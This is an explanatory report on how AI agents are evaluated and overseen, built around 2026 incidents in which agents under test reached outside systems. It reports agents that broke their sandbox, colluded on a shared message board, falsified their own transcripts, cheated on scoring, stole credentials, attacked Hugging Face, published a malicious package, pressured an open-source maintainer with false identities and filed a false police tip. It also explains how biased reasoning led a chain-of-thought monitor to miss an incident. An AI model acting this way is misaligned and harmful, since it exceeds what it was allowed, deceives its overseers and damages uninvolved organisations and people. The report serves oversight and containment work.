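# Independent Oversight of AI Agents, and Who Should Audit Their Evaluators

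## Who tests and monitors AI agents, and what does each of them check?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that acts over many steps with little or no human direction. It runs code or sends messages itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is its developer. Independent oversight means people outside the developer test the agents, watch them at work, or check the developer's claims about them. Few organisations can do this, and most of them need the developer's permission to do it well.

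In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI agents, some run by outside evaluators, reached the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

### How an evaluation run works

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, and whoever runs it is the evaluator. To test an agent, the evaluator writes a task, picks the tools, and starts the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The agent works until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. A scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the agent passed. The transcript is the record of the run. It includes the agent's actions and, if the evaluator can get it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.

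*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and the UK. The institutes gave two models tasks in nine languages involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden hostile instruction. The agent passed if it ignored that instruction and failed if it refused the whole job. Two other models scored each transcript, as did human annotators, so the institutes could count how often the models and the people disagreed. All the tools in this part of the exercise were simulated, which made the test less realistic but kept the agents from affecting anything real.

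Tests of hacking ability are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's version, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find the flag. The prompt doesn't specify a method. Scoring is easy, since the agent either produces the flag or doesn't, but the attack has to work against running software, so safety depends much more on the sandbox than it does when every tool is fake.

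The volume of testing has also grown. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. In July 2026, it went back over 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. People can't read that many transcripts closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had only 122 runs to review after an incident of its own, and even then it combined automated scanning with expert reading, according to its *Incident Report*.

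### Why evaluators lower the safeguards

Developers release their models with cyber safeguards, which are filters that block hacking requests, but evaluators often switch them off for capability tests. If a filter stops the agent at its second step, the score doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting past the filter. Anthropic gives roughly this reason, and says the practice is safe only if the sandbox contains the agent. With the filters off, the Claude models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training, which shapes how the model itself behaves.

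Evaluators decide separately whether to give an agent internet access. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are meant to run without it. AISI deliberately turned it on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. There is a decent case for this, because a model without network access may look weaker than it is. But with the filters off and the network open, safety depends a good deal on the agent's own restraint and on how well the evaluator has worded the task. AISI concedes that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved.

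OpenAI (2026) points out that tests run with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability and do not show how its public models ordinarily behave. That distinction is fair, but it offers little reassurance to an organisation affected by such a test.

### Five activities that go under the name of testing

People use "testing", "auditing" and "oversight" loosely for at least five different jobs, so a developer can truthfully announce that outsiders have tested its model when those outsiders have done only one of those jobs.

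A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a software task takes skilled humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. When METR counted the detected cheats as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend and other scores that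 OpenAI supplied.

A containment test checks, before or during use, that the sandbox and its network limits hold. It tests the evaluator's equipment, and the agent's skill matters only because it puts pressure on that equipment. For example, evaluators can try every path to the internet before a run begins, which Anthropic lists among the steps that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Developers can also search for leaks after a run, though by then an agent has had the chance to use them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The company found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

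Monitoring means reviewing an agent's reasoning, actions or network traffic, either live or afterwards. Anthropic has built a live classifier that checks for an agent aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. AISI had nothing similar in July 2026, and its security staff noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring three days after the unsanctioned activity had begun.

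An audit checks another party's claims or practices against a standard and reports the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. One of the closer approximations so far is METR's (2026) review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR read the argument together with unpublished material from Anthropic and judged, in the original version of its review, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review shows that an outsider can publicly disagree with the developer that gave it access. However, METR had no settled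 standard to judge against, as auditors of company accounts do.

An incident investigation reconstructs something that has already gone wrong. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement with OpenAI covered those three topics but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Such investigators may publish a redaction statement, a note on whether the developer removed anything that mattered to their conclusions. The note covers what the developer cut from the report, so it doesn't reveal questions that were never in scope.

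### Who the evaluators are, and who pays them

AI developers do most of the evaluation themselves. For example, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was an internal OpenAI benchmark of hacking ability, run on models set up to refuse fewer requests.

Developers also hire outside firms to test their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the US, has tested models for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. A hired firm's role can be ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's findings, work that probes the same claims by different methods, and work that adds expertise or staff the developer is short of. The third kind is useful but hardly a check on the developer. Anthropic says its external partners build and help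 run its test environments and also provide independent assessments.

The nonprofits rely on donations. According to METR, its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Redwood Research, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, also has philanthropic backing. By July 2022 it had received more than $9.4 million in grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum.

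Governments run the remaining group. AISI is part of the UK government, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hired firm (Irregular, Apollo Research) | Usually the developer | The developer | Depends on a private contract |
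| Nonprofit (METR, Redwood Research) | Donors | The developer, except for models already public | Sometimes the developer, for findings that rest on confidential material |
| State institute (UK AISI, US CAISI) | The government | The developer, for unreleased models or models without filters | The government; any veto for developers is unclear |

The last column is the least certain. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the 2026 incidents gives Irregular's fees or publication rights. METR was more open about its position, disclosing in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally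 understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public material, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators disagree about how they should be funded. METR regards independent funding as part of what keeps its research accurate. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate because it thinks evaluation should grow into an industry like established ones. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists safeguards, including refusing any fee that depends on the result and keeping staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.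 METR's arrangement seems to create less of a financial conflict, but METR still depends on developers, who can refuse it access next time. METR also has ties to the state, since AISI, one of its funders, intends to have METR review the incident in AISI's own tests.

Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a tester or auditor is competent and impartial. No accreditation is well established in this field yet, and the Frontier Model Forum says the standards for it are at an early stage.

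### Agents inside the developer and agents on sale

Outsiders can test a released model without anyone's permission. METR did so with several models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks those tests as having had no company involvement. Such tests miss the agents that a developer uses only internally, to write code or run experiments, often before the public knows the model exists. These agents may be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer filters.

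OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule requiring outsiders to test each model before release would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well as products. METR also warns that a later model might appear to misbehave less only because it has become better at evading monitoring, and that a pre-release test cannot distinguish this from real improvement without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

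Some of that access now exists. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In 2026 METR took steps toward this arrangement with two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. Each tested the monitoring of the company's internal agents and found new weaknesses. METR's *Why donate?* describes the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment METR led of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

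### When the evaluator is the source of the harm

All these arrangements grew out of the concern that a developer might miss or play down the dangers of its own model. By August 2026 the tests themselves were also a risk, because agents had reached outside organisations from tests run by a developer's own team, a hired firm and a state institute. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, as it acknowledged in a statement reported by CyberScoop, while AISI had opened it on purpose.

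This report has no record of a comparable incident at the nonprofits, but they also have access that attackers might want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and said it believed no sensitive information had leaked.

Before these incidents, developers mostly wanted evaluators to provide security that protected the developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum expects an outside assessor to show that it can handle data strictly, keep confidences and control access to what it learns. In the same document, the Forum lists secure environments for testing dangerous capabilities among the things the field still has to develop. An organisation whose website shares a name with a fictional target has no contract with the evaluator and probably doesn't know that a test is under way. Someone would have to check the evaluator's sandbox on that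 organisation's behalf, and have the authority to stop the test if the sandbox fails to contain the agent.

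## What happened when tests of agents reached outside systems in 2026?

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its servers and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The intruder turned out to be a group of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed further cases in which agents had acted on other people's systems. The cases vary widely in severity and in how the agents got out, and some of the evaluators' first explanations were later revised.

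### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on a known software flaw. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages through a shared internal server. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used them to reach the internet. They also used the server to find and talk to one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

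Most of the agents that looked for a way out of the test had tasks that were impossible because the benchmark's developers had accidentally included flaws that an attacker can't exploit. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible, but such a large difference suggests that agents mostly tried to get around the test when they couldn't pass it honestly.

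The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 had joined. Greenblatt and his two co-investigators from METR estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part. Those that did were fairly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small falsifications.

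Most of this work was about the scoring. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving anything. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and stopped on the first day. Instead they spent several days trying to get past the check they expected. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

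Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first disclosure, on 21 July. The investigators' reading is better supported because it draws on the agents' chain of thought. The two readings don't differ very much, though, since the agents did take private benchmark files and were cheating on either account.

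On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents made Hugging Face's data-processing system reveal internal information and then run commands they chose. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to help. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and the attack slowed. Hugging Face cut off what remained of it on 13 July.

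By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing units and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the technical timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also read some operational records of search queries.

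Customers therefore seem to have suffered little harm, but Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's July updates, the agents also used four accounts belonging to other people, on four other services. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the remaining two. The relay seems to have been an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, reports that the customer had left an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code. Modal says that nobody compromised its own platform.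 OpenAI said in the same updates that its agents had used "a few" more accounts in evaluations other than the one involving the Hugging Face attack.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen earlier versions of the same behaviour. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and over the following days other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet this way. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents that reached the web through OpenAI's own controlled gateway found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a repository and a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence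 that this was connected to the July attack.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

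OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant. So the company already had the relevant information, but the people with the authority to keep the test switched off seem either not to have received it or not to have thought it important.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's next internal alert, on 19 July, was about agents breaking further into its own research servers. Some of these agents were running on a different unreleased model. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the internet, the two companies established that they were looking at the same attack. OpenAI's monitoring never identified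 the activity as an attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had noticed the attack within days, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but filters of the kind that OpenAI had switched off for its agents blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

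In its August report, OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents all at once. But its own findings make the attack look less like a fluke. Staff reviewed the training of the main model involved, an internal prototype, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings. The rates of such probing and of the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both rose during one training run. OpenAI also found that the instructions and tools it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but the July test ran without them.

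### An open network at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. These involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. All six took place in test environments built by Irregular. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it until the review.

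Four of the runs caused what Anthropic considered the most serious harm. The fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In a later summary, Anthropic added that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, though the July account does not mention any deletion.

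Claude Mythos 5 did its damage indirectly, by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. The package was meant to get into the systems of the model's fictional target. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials leaked from that scanner to get into the company's database. The model had not targeted the company or identified it before publishing the package.

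In the remaining run, an internal research model also couldn't reach its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three at first. Neither of those two had noticed anything. So for about three months, the victim, the firm that built the test and the developer that ordered it had all missed a break-in.

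The July review missed a fourth incident because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a batch of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review that had not yet properly begun. In one of the runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

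Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe. This result is much stronger than July's, but it still depends on one Claude model detecting another's misconduct.

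Other developers' models had run in the same environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target, and had operated the site with credentials it found. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. By then, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and promised a full account once it had the facts. The security executive Katie Moussouris was "taken aback"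 by how long the developers had taken to notice such behaviour and by the lack of live monitoring, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the testing firm's account. The scenario was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to anyone, but the check missed an obscure real website. Models from several customers then targeted that site in a few runs.

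Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It says nobody spotted them because permitted traffic in a hacking test also looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools raise alarms about nearly everything. Customers also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which can't leave much time for reading logs. These problems make incidents hard to detect, but checking whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet is much easier than finding one bad run among thousands.

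Irregular maintains that every disclosure after Anthropic's of 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, arising from a single scenario. This explanation fits OpenAI's case and probably Meta's. If it is right, several developers' models may have attacked the same organisation, and adding up the disclosures would overstate the number of victims. But it doesn't cover everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario, and only the Opus 4.7 runs involved a matching company name. In its statement, Irregular concentrates on that case and does not discuss the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

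The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular stresses that the models received the internal addresses of the simulated target and that nothing told them to go elsewhere. Anthropic says the prompts never stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, since giving a model the right address doesn't tell it that other addresses are off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

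### Anthropic changes its mind

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. The models had been told they were offline, so they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

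By September it had withdrawn much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's chain of thought. After a longer investigation, it identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when the next step could do harm.

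The main evidence comes from experiments in which staff restarted a model partway through its recorded run, sometimes after editing what it had seen. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the output came from a real system. The model could apparently interpret the signs correctly, but did so less well when it had a task to finish.

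The internal research model also looks worse than it did in July. When staff restarted its run from various points, it usually carried on with the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 treated the company as real but also as part of the exercise, because of the matching name. It went ahead with the attack much less often when staff added hints that nobody had authorised it.

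Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to tell from this experiment how they would behave on the real internet.

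The September account is the more convincing one because it tests the models' stated beliefs instead of assuming they are true. It also raises a problem for anyone who relies on reading transcripts. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which looks for sabotage and reckless conduct in the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as not real. These findings do not excuse the people who set up the tests. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and it admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. METR has since signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently.

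### The UK institute's test

AISI's incident happened in the same week as Anthropic's review, but its network was open by design. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, on which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those attempts took 19 actions that reached real people or services outside the exercise.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about a fifth, compared with one of 35 for Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. These rates are less reliable than they appear because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.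 According to OpenAI, Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI says most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

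On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part six days later, on 3 August.

Faulty tasks are part of the explanation. In a number of the runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area. ExploitGym included impossible tasks, and Anthropic's models went looking on the internet after failing to reach their simulated targets. Agents clearly seem more likely to leave the permitted area when they can't solve a task as intended. But some of AISI's agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing faulty tasks would probably reduce the number of incidents without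 ending them.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported a set of milder cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In the best-documented case, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene and inviting the police to get in touch.

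The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. They did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip, and called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic stopped the automated process that had produced the tip when it discovered what had happened, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems.

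In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of giving up. That explanation fits the government forms case, but the police tip looks more like a gap in the instructions, because Claude had no rule against submitting forms. Anthropic informed the White House and the government agencies involved, and says it is changing its training.

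Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, which seems right on the evidence so far. But the tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope, and a search for breached systems would not have found it. It also took far longer to come to light than the actions of AISI's agents, which were much more aggressive.

### Three ways out

Irregular stressed in its statement to the press, as Semafor reported, that its case was not a "sandbox escape", and AISI says the same about its own. Both are right. The distinction makes little difference to the organisation whose systems were reached, but it matters more to anyone checking an evaluator, because each failure calls for a different check. A checker would have to attack the sandbox to find the weakness that OpenAI's agents used, whereas at Irregular it would have been enough to test whether the network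 was really closed. At AISI the sandbox and the network both worked as planned, so a checker could only have challenged the decision to allow internet access.

| Failure | Test | What happened outside | Who noticed first | Time until the evaluator or developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke the sandbox | OpenAI's internal ExploitGym runs, July | Break-in at Hugging Face; use of four accounts on other services | Hugging Face | 12 days from first internet access |
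| Someone left the sandbox open by mistake | Irregular's tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models, from January | Break-ins at several organisations; malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the April incident; about seven for the one in January |
| The evaluator allowed internet access on purpose | AISI's hacking exercise, July | Attempt to plant malicious code; deception of real people; no known harm | AISI's security staff | Three days |
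| The developer allowed internet access on purpose | Anthropic's website tasks, July | False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 72 days |

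## How is containment tested, and what can a clean result show?

Before July 2026, Anthropic's hacking tests relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain the agent. If that configuration was wrong, there was little else to keep the agent off the internet. On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a longer set of precautions. Anthropic says it follows these precautions itself, and it has resumed outside hacking tests on those terms.

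### What Anthropic asked of its evaluators

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. This check is probably the easiest of the precautions, and it would have exposed the open connection behind all four of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular.

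Evaluators should then have the model attack the sandbox. The model reads the sandbox's configuration to look for weaknesses, then tries to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, internet access stays disabled, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length before the real test starts, because a test may involve thousands of runs.

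Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that researchers at Oxford and AISI had already built. They put each sandbox inside a virtual machine to contain any agent that escaped. The leading models of March 2026 escaped when the sandbox had a common configuration mistake, but they failed at the harder scenarios and found no new flaws.

In July, about four months later, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. The two results are compatible, since the benchmark had only 18 scenarios, all based on known weaknesses, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. But the March result did not show that a carefully configured sandbox would hold. The models also did better on the benchmark when they had larger budgets, so a short escape test can miss what a long run would find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can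 and cannot do* (2024) argues that success at a task proves that a model has an ability, but sets only a lower bound on what it can do. If a model fails to escape, the sandbox may be sound, or the model may have had too little time.

Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI says that the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. AISI had published this by 22 July, so it had the warning three days before its agents began acting against real people.

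A task can also become impossible partway through. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort, but the command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. In the transcript, Anthropic counted seven further attempts to give up. The agent needed a working way to quit, since checking beforehand that the task had a solution wouldn't have helped.

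The prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, an instruction still applies, but a claim is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

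Anthropic's restarts of Opus 4.7 support this advice. With the transcript unedited, the model acted against the real company's site in about 69% of restarts. When staff added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate was almost the same, at 67%. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note in the prompt directly prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

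Mythos 5 may be harder to restrain this way. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often after AISI edited the summary it was working from to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit supplied a fact and didn't forbid anything, so this isn't quite the same experiment. Still, wording that stops one model may not stop the next. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

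The last precaution is live monitoring. A monitor, which may be another model or a set of rules, checks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise throughout the run. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. The Australian guidance also recommends that operators rehearse an emergency shutdown and give agents only short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

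Anthropic has asked the organisations testing its models for these commitments, but it describes no outside check that they keep them.

### AISI's case for keeping the internet on

AISI had left internet access on in July so that agents could fetch tools as an attacker would. A government that relied on scores from models tested without it might underestimate the threat.

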